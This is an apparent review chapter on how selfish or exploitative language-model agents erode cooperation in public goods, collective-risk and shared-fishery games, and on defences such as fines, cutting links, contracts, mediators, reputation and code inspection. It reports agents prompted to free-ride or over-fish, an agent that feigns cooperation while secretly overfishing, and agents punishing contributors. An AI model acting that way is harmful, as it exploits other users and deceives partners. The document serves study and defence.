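Most of the experiments with language models described so far used groups of two to seven agents. They show that one free-rider can lower a group's earnings, but they don't show whether ten free-riders do ten times as much harm as one, or whether free-riders harm a large group less than a small one.

In a linear public goods game where each player contributes everything or nothing, welfare efficiency equals the share of players who contribute. If a tenth of the players defect, the direct loss is a tenth of the group's possible gain, regardless of group size. If welfare falls by more than that, the other players must be contributing less in response.

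### Strategies in groups of up to 256

Measuring the reaction takes thousands of groups with different mixes of players, which is expensive when a model has to choose every move. Willis and colleagues instead had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies once, then ran the strategies as ordinary code. Each model described a strategy in words and then translated it into a program. The researchers prompted the models for either a Selfish strategy, using the four words listed earlier, or a Collective one, using "altruistic", "benevolent", "collective" or "prosocial".

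Each model wrote 512 strategies per attitude for each of the public goods, collective-risk and common-pool resource games, for a total of 9,216 programs. The researchers replaced programs that crashed but kept those with poor strategic logic, since a user might deploy those too.

The programs played 20 rounds in groups of 4, 16, 64 or 256. After each round, each program received the number of others that had cooperated, but not which ones. All the programs in a group came from the same model. The researchers varied the share of Selfish programs from none to all and drew 200 random groups for every mix.

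### Why welfare collapses near 40%

In the public goods game, welfare in Claude and GPT groups collapsed when the Collective share was around 40%. Willis and colleagues infer that these models' Collective strategies generally keep cooperating as long as a sizeable minority of the others do, and stop when fewer cooperate.

The change can be sharp, as shown by two programs printed in the paper, the most typical of GPT's strategies for this game. The Collective program contributes in the first round, and afterwards whenever at least half the group contributed in the previous round. The Selfish program starts by defecting and contributes only after a steady majority has done so.

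Suppose a group of 64 has 32 copies of the Collective program and 32 of the Selfish one. Only the Collective copies contribute in the first two rounds. The Selfish copies join them from the third round and defect in the last. Efficiency is about 93%. If a Selfish copy replaces one Collective copy, only 31 players contribute in the first round. The Collective copies then stop, nobody contributes again, and efficiency is about 2%.

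Real mixes of strategies have many thresholds, so the curve falls gradually rather than abruptly. Claude's two most typical strategies would recover from a 40% Collective share in a large group, so stricter strategies in its set must cause its collapse.

Gemini's Collective strategies were the least cooperative of the three models', but its groups kept a good level of welfare even when every strategy was Selfish. This seems to be because its Selfish strategies cooperate more readily, especially in the first round. When every player waits for others to contribute first, cooperation never starts. GPT's Selfish strategies almost always waited, and groups with a majority of them came close to the lowest possible welfare. The damage caused by a user asking for a selfish strategy can therefore vary greatly between models.

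### When some defection raises the total

In the collective-risk game, Willis and colleagues set the threshold at half the group. Everyone receives 2 if enough players contribute, and each defector keeps an extra 1. In a group of 64, the totals are:

| Contributors | Group's total | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 128 | 75% |
| 48 | 144 | 87% |
| 32 | 160 | 100% |
| 31 | 33 | 0% |
| 0 | 64 | 24% |

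Starting from full cooperation, each of the first 32 defectors raises the group's total payoff by 1, because the group doesn't need that contribution, but the 33rd lowers it by 127.

This is why an even mix of strategies earned more than a mostly Collective one. Claude groups reached high welfare with about 40% Collective strategies, while GPT groups needed about 45% and Gemini groups about 50%.

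When Selfish strategies were in the majority, welfare fell faster in larger groups. Chance probably explains much of this. If each player has a 40% chance of contributing, a group of four has at least two contributors about 52% of the time. A group of 64 has at least 32 contributors only about 7% of the time, because random differences between players largely cancel out.

In the common-pool resource game, Gemini groups of four did well with any mix of strategies, but Gemini groups of 64 reached only 50% efficiency even when every strategy was Collective. A developer who tested Gemini only in groups of four would have missed this problem. Collective groups from the other two models did well at every size.

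### When users copy whoever earns more

These tests fix the share of Selfish strategies, but in practice people choose their own assistants. To model this, the researchers simulated 512 users, each with one of the three models and one of the two attitudes. In every generation, each user played four games in random groups. Each user then compared earnings with another user chosen at random and sometimes copied that user's model and attitude, under the payoff-biased imitation rule given earlier. A user who switched received a new strategy from the matching set.

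The next table shows the averages from 100 runs, each after about 2,000 generations.

| Game | Efficiency, groups of 4 | Collective users | Efficiency, groups of 64 | Collective users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 40% | 4% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 18% | 23% | 9% |
| Common-pool resource | 91% | 56% | 15% | 19% |

Cooperation collapsed in both games. The 23% for the collective-risk game is higher than the 4% for public goods, but it is about what a group of 64 gets when nobody contributes.

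Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups protect cooperation through group selection. Groups made up only of Collective users can earn a lot, which leads others to copy their members. If half the users are Collective, one in 16 groups of four is all-Collective, while a group of 64 almost never is.

Because groups form at random, a Selfish user is about as likely as a Collective user to meet three Collective partners. All-Collective groups therefore favour the Collective attitude only if a Selfish user in one member's place would have earned less because its defection made the others stop cooperating. One member's choice often has that effect in a group of four, but rarely in a group of 64. A further test is consistent with this explanation: when each user played 16 games per generation instead of four, which evens out luck in the draw of partners, the efficiencies changed by at most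 two percentage points.

The larger groups also faced a stronger temptation to free-ride in the public goods game. The pot's multiplier was 2 at every size, so a player who contributed 1 got back 0.5 in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of group size from that of this smaller return. Large groups might do less badly with public goods such as free software, which don't lose value for each user as more people use them.

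The results also depend on how closely users follow earnings. In the main runs, users had only a 73% chance of copying the better earner, even when the gap in earnings was as large as possible. When users were four times as sensitive to earnings, efficiency in the public goods game fell to 49% in groups of four and 1% in groups of 64. But large groups did worse than small ones in all three games at every setting.

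### Fixed strategies and anonymous players

A fixed program can react during a game, but only in ways its rules specify. A deployed assistant could notice that cooperation had collapsed and try to restart it. It could also find new ways to exploit the others, so it is hard to tell whether results from fixed strategies overstate or understate the damage.

Anonymity more clearly makes the results worse. A player who sees only how many others cooperated can't single out a free-rider, and free-riders have no reputation to lose. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), agents could see how others had behaved. Twelve agents played a game in which a donor gives up some resources and the recipient gets twice as much. No pair met twice, so giving could benefit an agent only through its reputation. The half that earned most survived each generation, and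 new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

Over ten generations, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents developed cooperation and increasingly elaborate ways to punish free-riders, while GPT-4o agents became less trusting. So when agents have reputations, copying successful agents doesn't always lead to defection, but reputations weren't enough to maintain trust among GPT-4o agents. Both models are now old, and the experiment used 12 agents, far fewer than 64.

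Anonymity is a fair assumption for the overloaded online service that Willis and colleagues imagine and for crawlers that pose as ordinary browsers, but it would be a poor one for a few companies' agents that trade with each other every day.

### Five defectors among 104 agents

Chen and colleagues studied a large group without anonymity, a network of 104 language-model agents with an average of six neighbours each. In each of five rounds, every agent played a separate prisoner's dilemma with each neighbour. It could see who that neighbour was and what had happened in their last three rounds together. The researchers placed five persistent defectors at random in the network.

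The defectors lowered the cooperation rate from 0.954 to 0.830 with GPT-5.5 and from 0.779 to 0.654 with GLM-4.7. The network's structure allows a closer estimate of how much of this drop came from the defectors' own moves. The five defectors have six neighbours each, so together they make 30 of the 624 moves in a round, and their neighbours make another 30 against them.

| Percentage points of cooperation | GPT-5.5 | GLM-4.7 |
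|---|---|---|
| Total drop | 12.4 | 12.5 |
| Defectors' own moves | 4.6 | 3.7 |
| Neighbours' moves against defectors, at most | 4.6 | 3.7 |
| Moves between ordinary agents, at least | 3.2 | 5.0 |

The third row is calculated as if neighbours refused to cooperate with the defectors from the first round. This is an extreme assumption, since the ordinary agent began by cooperating in all five pairs that Chen and colleagues print as examples. Even so, it does not account for the whole drop, so ordinary agents must also have cooperated less with each other. Harrell and Traeger found a similar spillover in people, although the language-model agents here met the defectors and their other partners in the same rounds.

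The agents' memory is a likely mechanism. After each round, an ordinary agent wrote itself a note of at most two sentences covering all its games, focusing on whether cooperation or defection felt safer. One exploitative neighbour could therefore affect how the agent treated the other five. An agent with a separate record for each partner might retaliate more precisely.

The estimate assumes that the defectors had an average number of neighbours. With GPT-5.5, they would have needed about eight neighbours each to account for the whole drop, which is unlikely with random placement. The results average only three runs, which is a bigger weakness. Five rounds are also too few to tell whether cooperation would have recovered once everyone had learned which agents to avoid.

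Chen and colleagues didn't vary the number of defectors in this game, but they did vary the number of agitators in a simulated financial crisis, where one, five or ten agents urged the others to withdraw their money and spread rumours. The other agents' opinions shifted by about 2.8 points on a seven-point scale in all three cases. The crisis itself might have produced much of this shift, because the comparison was with a survey taken before the agents interacted, not with a full run without agitators. The result therefore doesn't establish that one agitator does as much harm as ten.

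### A greedy newcomer

An earlier experiment gave a group time to cooperate before adding a single exploiter. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin et al., 2024) introduced GovSim, a set of simulations in which five language-model agents share a lake, a pasture or a river. The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents choose their catches privately, learn what everyone took and then talk. The remaining stock then doubles, up to the 100-ton limit. Five agents can take 10 tons each per month indefinitely, but if the stock drops below 5 tons, it never recovers.

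In the newcomer test, four GPT-4o agents interacted for three months before a fifth joined. The fifth had instructions to maximise its own profit without concern for the others, and it had no information about what the group had agreed.

| | Without newcomer | With newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that lasted all 12 months | 53.3% | 33.3% |
| Average months survived | 9.3 | 6.6 |
| Average gain per agent (maximum 120) | 66.0 | 34.8 |
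| Equality of gains (maximum 100) | 94.4 | 71.7 |

Each of the three simulations had five runs, so the difference in the first row is between eight runs and five, which could easily be chance. Gains fell by almost half, which is more striking. In one run that went well, the newcomer took a large amount in its first month, and the others then persuaded it to hold back.

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishing simulation without the newcomer and then mixed two models. DeepSeek-V3 fished sustainably on its own, while GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake almost at once. Efficiency here is the total catch as a share of the largest sustainable catch.

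| GPT-4o-mini agents out of five | Months survived | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 99.5% |
| 1 | 12.0 | 79.9% |
| 2 | 6.3 | 35.9% |
| 3 | 1.0 | 20.0% |
| 4 | 1.3 | 19.7% |
| 5 | 1.0 | 16.7% |

The second and third over-fishing agents caused most of the damage, and little was left to lose by the fourth. If one agent takes 20 tons and four take 10 each, the remaining 40 tons grow back to 80, and the group can rebuild the stock by taking less than 40 tons the next month. With more over-fishing agents, too few fish remain after the first month, which ends before the agents have had a chance to talk.

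The GPT-4o-mini agents cut their catches once the others explained the problem, so an agent that kept over-fishing would presumably do more harm. The damage also depended on the other agents in the group. Four DeepSeek-V3 agents lasted the full year with one GPT-4o-mini agent, but four GPT-4-turbo agents lasted only 3.7 months with one, although they did perfectly by themselves.

Talking might work less well on an agent that hides what it is doing. *The Subtle Art of Defection* (2025) simulates agents that seem cooperative at first and build credibility, then gradually take more. In its fishing example, one agent that secretly overfishes is enough to destroy the stock.

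*Reproducibility Study* (Silverio, 2026) found that some recent small models can sustain the lake's fish, which only the largest models could do in 2024. *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* (van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained to reason did better than general-purpose models of similar size. Over-fishing soon hurts the agent that does it, so an agent that calculates ahead has a selfish reason to hold back. It has no such reason to contribute in a one-shot public goods game, which may explain the finding that reasoning models free-ride more in public goods games.

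### One missing payment

A group that contributes just enough to reach its target can fail if one member gives slightly less. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), six agents played the same collective-risk game that Fernández Domingos and colleagues used. Each agent started with 40 units and contributed 0, 2 or 4 to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ended below 120 units, there was some chance, which the researchers varied, that a disaster would destroy whatever the agents had left. A fair share was therefore 2 units a round.

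Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite paid exactly that amount in almost every game. Qwen3-235B usually paid the same amount for nine rounds and then nothing in the last. All-Gemini groups always reached the target, but groups with five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

If the five contribute 20 units each and Qwen contributes 18, the pool holds 118. When the risk of disaster is 90%, Qwen's expected payoff falls from 20 units to 2.2, and each partner's falls from 20 to 2. By keeping 2 extra units, Qwen reduces the group's total expected payoff by about 108.

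Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.20 contributed more than a fair share, so groups of either model could make up for a defector's missing contribution. The excess wastes welfare when everyone in the group cooperates.

The study tested whether agents adapt to risk and to their partners. Four of the five models paid about as much when disaster was unlikely as when it was almost certain, and four paid even when there was no risk. The models did respond to their partners, but not in the way that would have earned them the most. With five scripted partners who never paid, the target was out of reach and every unit paid was wasted. Claude and GPT-5.6 Luna still paid about 8 units, and Qwen and Grok about 30. More than 11 of those 30 units came after the visible payments had already ruled out reaching the target, so uncertainty about the partners can't explain them.

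Some of this may come from the prompt, which told agents that the group "must" reach the target. When Huynh and colleagues used neutral wording and told agents that only their own payoff mattered, most contributed much less at zero risk. Most still responded little to differences in risk above zero.

The researchers also simulated which model would spread if agents copied higher earners. In a population of six, which forms a single group, Qwen spread most. All six share one pool and face the same disaster, so whoever contributes least always earns most, even when the group fails. When the risk of disaster was 90%, the models this process favoured reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for models picked at random.

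In a population of 30 that formed random groups of six, Gemini spread most at moderate and high risk. Agents could now compare themselves with members of other groups, including successful ones. The change appeared with as few as seven or eight agents. These results are consistent with those of Willis and colleagues, who varied group size in a population of 512. Together, the two studies suggest that cooperation survives best in small groups within a larger population.

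### Is there a critical mass?

Theorists have studied a similar question with "zealots", players who never change their strategy while everyone else copies higher earners. In *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots*, Cardillo and Masuda (2019) added zealots who always cooperate to populations of defectors and looked for a tipping point at which everyone switches to cooperation.

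There was a clear tipping point in the stag hunt, a game in which cooperating gives the highest payoff if enough others cooperate and defecting does otherwise. Tipping the population took about 0.4 zealots (committed cooperators) for every ordinary player when players followed payoffs fairly closely, and about 0.08 when they followed them loosely. The prisoner's dilemma generally had no tipping point. Defectors always earn more in that game, so zealots mostly give them someone to exploit.

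The zealots in that study were cooperators, but committed defectors would turn a cooperating population to defection at the same ratios, which correspond to about 29% and 7% of all players. The ratios are the same because the version of the stag hunt behind these figures is symmetric, with cooperating becoming the better choice once half the population cooperates. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, defectors need no critical mass, because even a single defector earns more than the cooperators and attracts imitators.

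The repeated public goods game of Willis and colleagues resembles both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma. Within a game, strategies that cooperate only if enough others do create a tipping point, as in the stag hunt, which is why the welfare curve bends near 40%. Between games, users in large groups who copy high earners face something closer to a prisoner's dilemma, and the Selfish attitude spreads whatever its initial share.

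The boundary between the two cases isn't strict. Cardillo and Masuda found a tipping point at about 25% zealots in the prisoner's dilemma on networks where a few players have very many links. It also appeared under a different copying rule.

Adding unconditional cooperators is an unreliable way to offset exploitative agents when players follow earnings closely. *Cooperative bots exhibit nuanced effects on cooperation across strategic frameworks* (Si, He and colleagues, 2024) found that, under this condition, cooperative bots made no difference in populations where anyone could meet anyone. On a grid where players met only their neighbours, the bots often reduced cooperation among the other players. Without bots, cooperators on a grid can survive by forming clusters.

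Language models may respond better to committed cooperators, because they react to what others do and not only to who earns most. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026), cooperation in groups of language models declined over ten rounds when no agent was committed to cooperating. Cooperation stopped declining when 10% of the agents were committed cooperators, and it rose when 20% were.

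## What protects a group from exploitative agents?

Fines, the loss of partners and binding contracts can reduce what an exploitative agent earns by defecting, but adding committed cooperators does not. An agent that responds to its payoffs may change its behaviour when it earns less, or its user may replace it. A program that follows a fixed rule cannot change in response, so a defence against it is useful only for the harm it prevents.

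### The price of a fine

A fine deters defection if the defector can expect to lose more than it gains. In a linear public goods game with n players and a multiplier of r, a player gains 1 − r/n from each token withheld. The condition is therefore

fine × chance of a fine > tokens withheld × (1 − r / n)

*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) adapts a four-player game from Fehr and Gächter. Each player gets 20 credits a round, and every credit contributed returns 0.4 credits to each member. A player who withholds all 20 credits gains 12 compared with contributing them, so a fine must exceed 12 credits to make withholding unprofitable if it is certain, and 24 if it comes only half the time. If the other players spend 5 credits between them on punishment, and each credit removes three from the defector, as in several experiments described earlier, the fine is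 15 credits, which is enough if it is certain but not if it comes half the time.

| | Defector | Other three together | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All contribute | 32 | 96 | 128 |
| One player keeps 20 credits | 44 | 72 | 116 |
| The same, with a fine of 15 | 29 | 67 | 96 |
| Nobody contributes | 20 | 60 | 80 |

The fine makes defection unprofitable, because it leaves the defector with less than the 32 credits it would have earned by contributing. But the fine also lowers the group's total by 20 credits, more than the 12 lost through the defection. If the defector contributes from then on in response to one fine, the group recovers the 20 credits after two more rounds. If the defector is a program that never reacts, the group loses 20 credits with every fine, and the other three would earn more by not fining it.

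A larger fine is needed to stop others from copying the defector. After losing 15 credits, the defector still has 29, while the others average about 22. At this rate of punishment, the fine has to exceed 22.5 credits for the defector to earn less than the others.

Punishing also lowers the punisher's own payoff, so each member would rather leave it to the others. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe this as a second-order dilemma. In a two-player game nobody else can do the punishing, so people who refused to cooperate with an extortioner gave up some of their own payoff.

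### What punishment does to people's earnings

Fehr and Gächter found that contributions stay high when people can punish each other and decline when they can't. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) tested how much punishment benefits the group. The researchers recruited 7,100 people and varied 14 features of the game at once, including group size, number of rounds and whether players could chat. They ran each of 180 settings with and without punishment. They looked for patterns in 160 of the settings, then checked those patterns in the other 20, running 8 to 12 games of each setting with punishment and 8 to 12 without.

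In those 20 settings, punishment raised average contributions from 74% to 82% of what players had. Average efficiency fell from 0.72 to 0.68, on a scale where 0 means that nobody contributes and 1 means that everyone contributes everything. The confidence interval for this fall just includes zero, but efficiency fell more in the first 160 settings, from 0.71 to 0.63. On average, then, people spent more on punishment than they gained from the extra cooperation.

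The measured effect of punishment varied widely between settings. It reduced efficiency by 44% in one setting (from 0.72 to 0.40) and raised it by 29% in another (from 0.63 to 0.81). The largest gain in the first 160 settings was 43%. These extremes probably overstate the true range, because each is based on few games. The researchers estimate that real differences between settings account for only about 37% of the variation among the 20 results, and that chance accounts for the rest.

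Communication mattered most in Alsobay and colleagues' statistical model. Scrambling the information about whether players could chat raised the model's prediction error by 60%, more than three times as much as for any other feature. Longer games made punishment more effective only if players could talk. The ratio between what punishers paid and what their targets lost, which is crucial in the arithmetic above, hardly helped to predict the results. None of the 553 people who tried to forecast the outcomes, 53 of them academics, did better than the model, so judging by intuition is risky here.

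Talking may help people agree on whom to punish and stop once that person has improved. It would presumably also help them notice that fines weren't changing a machine's behavior, but all the players in this experiment were human, and nobody has run it with such a machine.

### More cooperation or more welfare

An outside institution can take over punishment, but it must decide how large the fines should be. Nguyen and colleagues modelled an institution that fines every defector or rewards every cooperator, in a population whose members tend to copy higher earners. In their model, a bigger incentive always increases cooperation but not always welfare, which they count as everyone's payoffs minus the institution's spending. If payoffs strongly influence whom players copy, welfare is highest when the incentive is either zero or close to the level that exactly cancels a defector's advantage.

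For the four-player game above, with a population of 100, that level is a fine of about 12.2 credits. A much smaller fine costs money but still leaves defectors with the higher payoff, while a much larger one harms the remaining defectors more and adds little cooperation.

It is often best not to use fines at all. Nguyen and colleagues found that a fine typically raised welfare only when cooperation was exceptionally productive. In their example, the benefit was 25 times the cost. Rewards usually do better, as in the models of Han and colleagues. By their formula, if rewards and fines are equally efficient, rewards are better in a population of 100 as long as each unit spent changes the target's payoff by at least 0.09 units.

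That is a very low bar, but the model leaves out reasons to keep some punishment. In the experiment by Makovi and colleagues, for example, rewards removed the machine penalty only when people could also punish. The model also assumes that every player eventually copies successful strategies, which a fixed program doesn't do, although its user might.

### Fines among language models

*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2025) tested whether fines stop defection from spreading among language-model agents. Eight agents running Llama 3 70B met in groups of four to share a restaurant bill, as in the diners' game described earlier. Some were prompted to always order the cheap meal and punish anyone who didn't, and some of these also punished agents that failed to punish. Others were prompted to order the expensive meal until someone punished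 them. After each of ten meals, agents could switch to the strategy of a higher earner.

The defecting strategy took over when the researchers let the model decide how much a punishment should cost, but it died out when they fixed the target's loss at three or six times the punisher's cost. This is what we would expect from the size of the fines, but the evidence is thin, with only six runs, one for each combination of fine and starting mix. The prompts also told defectors to cooperate permanently after a single punishment, so the experiment could not show what happens when an agent keeps defecting after being fined.

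Agents may also punish the wrong targets. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested small Qwen models in a four-player public goods game with a punishment stage. The stage did not increase cooperation, and some agents punished contributors. Punishing contributors lowers welfare directly and gives them a reason to stop contributing, so an exploitative agent that can fine others could do more harm than one that only free-rides.

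Agents that write their own rules may avoid punishment altogether. In *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Phan, 2026), six agents could propose and vote on rules every ten turns. They never proposed a costly punishment in 30 runs, although only ten of those runs used a public goods game. They preferred minimum contributions and appeals to fairness, which an exploiter can ignore. An automated search from outside the group, which tried many sets of rules, did arrive at punishment. The rules it found were for agents to contribute all 10 tokens each round and to spend a token punishing anyone who gave less.

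With a multiplier of 1.5, these fixed rules scored 0.47 on a measure that combines productivity, survival and harm, compared with 0.38 for the rules that agents wrote themselves. Niranjani and colleagues then lowered the multiplier to 0.75, so that every contribution destroyed value. The fixed rules then scored 0.48, below both the agents' own rules (0.54) and having no rules (0.51), because they kept forcing everyone to contribute. A group that automates its punishment therefore also needs a way to switch it off when contributions destroy value.

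Agents may be more likely to punish when others are watching. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025), 64.8% of language-model agents punished a selfish act when others could see them do it, compared with 48.9% in private. Public punishment might therefore help a group of agents share the burden of punishing, but it also lets an exploiter see whom to retaliate against. In the four-player game with 20 credits, players never learn who punished them.

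### Cutting defectors off

A group that cannot change a defector may be able to avoid it. Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, used bots to help people avoid defectors. Each group was a network of 16 people with about four human neighbours each. In each of 30 rounds, a person either cooperated with all their neighbours, paying 5 cents per neighbour to give each one 10 cents, or defected against all of them. After every round, the software picked 5% of all pairs and let one member of each pair cut or form the link between them.

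In most conditions, each person also had one bot as a neighbour. Some of the bots simply cooperated or played tit for tat, which did not stop cooperation from declining. Other bots always cooperated and also offered their human neighbour an extra chance to change a link. What they offered made a large difference:

| Bots' offer | Cooperation at the start | Cooperation at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
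| Cut or form a link with a random person | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| Form a link with a cooperator | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| Cut a link with a defector | 60.4% | 79.4% |

There were eight groups in each condition. The offers to cut links also worked when people knew which of their neighbours were bots.

The bots helped partly by letting people cut links to defectors sooner. A person linked to a defector got the opportunity to cut that link in the next round, whereas without bots they had only about a 53% chance of getting any opportunity in 30 rounds. Introducing people to cooperators backfired because it also gave defectors new people to exploit.

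A defector earns 10 cents a round from each cooperating neighbour and loses that income when the neighbour leaves. The neighbour saves 5 cents, so the pair loses 5 cents a round between them, and the group gains only if people then cooperate more. People did cooperate more in this experiment. The number of links fell at first but recovered by the end, and cooperators gradually came to earn more than defectors.

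Shirado and Christakis then tried a single bot with five links, which was enough to raise cooperation in a group of 16. The bot dropped neighbours who defected and linked to cooperators instead. It advised its neighbours to leave defectors or, if they had no defecting neighbours, to link to another cooperator. Introductions to cooperators had failed when bots offered nothing else, but they made up more than half of this bot's later advice, when there were fewer defectors to benefit from them.

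The defectors in these groups were people, and many of them began to cooperate. An automated defector with a fixed rule would keep defecting, but it would lose most of its income as its neighbours cut their links to it. Unlike a fine, cutting a link protects the person who does it even if the defector doesn't change its behaviour.

Avoidance works only if people can recognize defectors, though. People in the experiment kept the same name throughout, so a defector could not return as a stranger. Avoidance also requires separate relationships that people can end one at a time. Members of a public goods game or users of an overloaded website cannot cut off one free-rider unless there is a way to exclude it from the shared resource, and SourceHut could do this only by blocking entire cloud providers.

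### Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

Changing the rules of the interaction can make it in an agent's own interest to cooperate. *CoopEval* compares four such changes, using the same six models and four dilemmas for each. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Each was prompted to maximise its own points.

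Two of the dilemmas were a prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game. The third was the trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns. The fourth was the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each claim between $2 and $5. If the claims are equal, both players receive that amount. Otherwise, the player who claimed less receives the lower claim plus $2, and the other receives the lower claim minus $2. Claiming a dollar less than the other player always earns more than matching their claim, so two players who reason this through both claim $2, although they could have had $5 each.

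The prisoner's dilemma shows how each rule changes a defector's payoff. In this version, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0.

Under repetition, the same players have an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. If an agent defects and its partner then defects forever, the agent can expect 7 points in total, compared with 10 if both keep cooperating.

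Reputation works the same way, except that partners change every round and each agent sees its new partner's recent record. An agent that defects therefore loses the cooperation of partners it has not yet met.

A mediator is a third party that plays on behalf of any agent that delegates its move. It can announce that it will cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does. An agent that defects without delegating then gets 1 point against a delegating partner, instead of the 3 it would get against a cooperator. Delegating would have earned it 2.

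A contract makes players pay each other depending on what they do. If a defector has to pay a cooperating partner 2 points, defecting against a cooperator earns 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector earns 2 instead of nothing. Any payment above 1 point makes cooperation the better choice whatever the partner does. Unlike a fine, the payment only moves points from one player to another.

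Each agent wrote a proposal for a mediator or contract, the agents voted, and the winning proposal applied. The next table shows the average payoff over the four dilemmas, scaled so that 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the average payoff in a simulated population where models that earn more become more common.

| Rule | All six models equally common | After selection |
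|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including partners' past partners | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without any of these rules, selection eliminated GPT-4o, the only model that still cooperated fairly often. With repetition, a mediator or a contract, the models that sustained cooperation earned the most and took over. Willis and colleagues found the opposite, that selfish users spread, but their groups were large and anonymous, whereas these games had two or three players.

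Some agents can exploit others even when the group's total payoff is high. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude scored 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.45. Full cooperation gives the highest possible total in these games, so Gemini's extra payoff came out of other models' payoffs. The researchers describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. These gaps mostly closed once selection had removed the weaker models, but the users of those models would have borne the losses in the meantime.

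There is also little evidence about agents designed to exploit. All six agents tested were ordinary models whose goal was to earn points, and a contract or mediator gives such a model a reason to join. An agent that always defects could refuse both. A mediator would still protect the agents that delegated to it by defecting on their behalf. A contract, however, binds only those who accept it and needs someone who can collect the payments. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports that tests with deceptive and exploitative adversaries are still under way, as are tests of whether the same rules help agents collude.

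### Why reputation gave mixed results

Reputation did worst in this comparison, although in theory it can sustain cooperation as well as the other rules. Tewolde suggests that a contract states how the incentives have changed, while an agent that sees a partner's record has to work out what the record means and how others will interpret its response. Agents cooperated less when they also saw the records of their partner's past partners.

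The models defected 80 to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round, but they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. An exploiter in such a system would benefit from defecting and then returning under a new name, because the models would treat it better as a stranger than as a reliable partner. Treating all strangers with suspicion would remove this advantage, but it would also shut out honest newcomers. A deposit larger than the gain from one defection would deter exploiters from returning under new names and still admit honest newcomers who could afford it.

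Reputation worked better when agents could explain their judgements. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a gossip system in which an agent that is helped or refused help tells everyone what happened, in one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism. They tested it in games where no pair met twice, so an agent could not repay or punish a partner directly. Without gossip, four models that answer without extended reasoning cooperated between 0% and 36% of the time. Gossip raised cooperation. When the group included persistent defectors, the other agents identified them and gradually stopped helping them. This is one of the few direct tests of a defence against automated defectors.

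Zhu and colleagues also proved when such cooperation can be stable. If helping takes c points from the giver and gives b points to the recipient, an agent must value a point in the next round at no less than c/b of a point now. When the recipient gains twice what the giver loses, the minimum is half a point. The game must also have no known end, which rules out the backward reasoning described earlier.

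Gossip systems are vulnerable to lies, because an exploiter could slander cooperators or praise its accomplices. Zhu and colleagues report that agents resisted false gossip by comparing it with their own experience, but an agent with little experience has little to compare it with. Agents may also be reluctant to criticise. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025) describes another gossip system that sustained cooperation, in which 90% of the gossip was positive. Such a system can help cooperators find each other, but the main penalty for an exploiter would be that other agents don't mention it.

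### Checking an agent before it joins

Inspection could keep an exploitative agent out of a group before it does any harm. Willis and colleagues had models write their strategies as code partly so that developers could read, test and reject them. For example, an unprovoked defection in the first or last round is visible in a few lines of code.

A strategy can also be tested against every possible history of a game. Willis and colleagues did this for a seven-round game, repeating each of the 5,461 histories 30 times because some strategies make random choices. The test measures how often a strategy cooperates after each history, so it would expose an agent that defects only when the others are sure to forgive it. It needs almost no resources from the group, because it requires no other players and no further calls to a language model.

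But the number of possible histories grows quickly with the length of the game. The 20-round games in Willis and colleagues' main experiments have about 370 billion. A strategy that behaves well for seven rounds and then starts to defect would pass the shorter test, and someone would have to read the code to find the rule. Good behaviour in a group of four also doesn't guarantee good results in a larger one, as Gemini's strategies showed. Willis and colleagues therefore recommend that developers also run the mixed-group tests described earlier. Those tests still cover only one model at a time, while a real service would host agents from many models.

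Inspection also works only if the agent runs the same program that was inspected. A platform could ensure this by running the submitted code itself, but it can't do so for outside visitors, such as crawlers that pose as browsers. An agent that uses a language model to choose each move has no fixed strategy to read, so a tester can only sample its behaviour. A short trial can mislead, since some of the models Liu and colleagues tested cooperated far less once they could see a long history.
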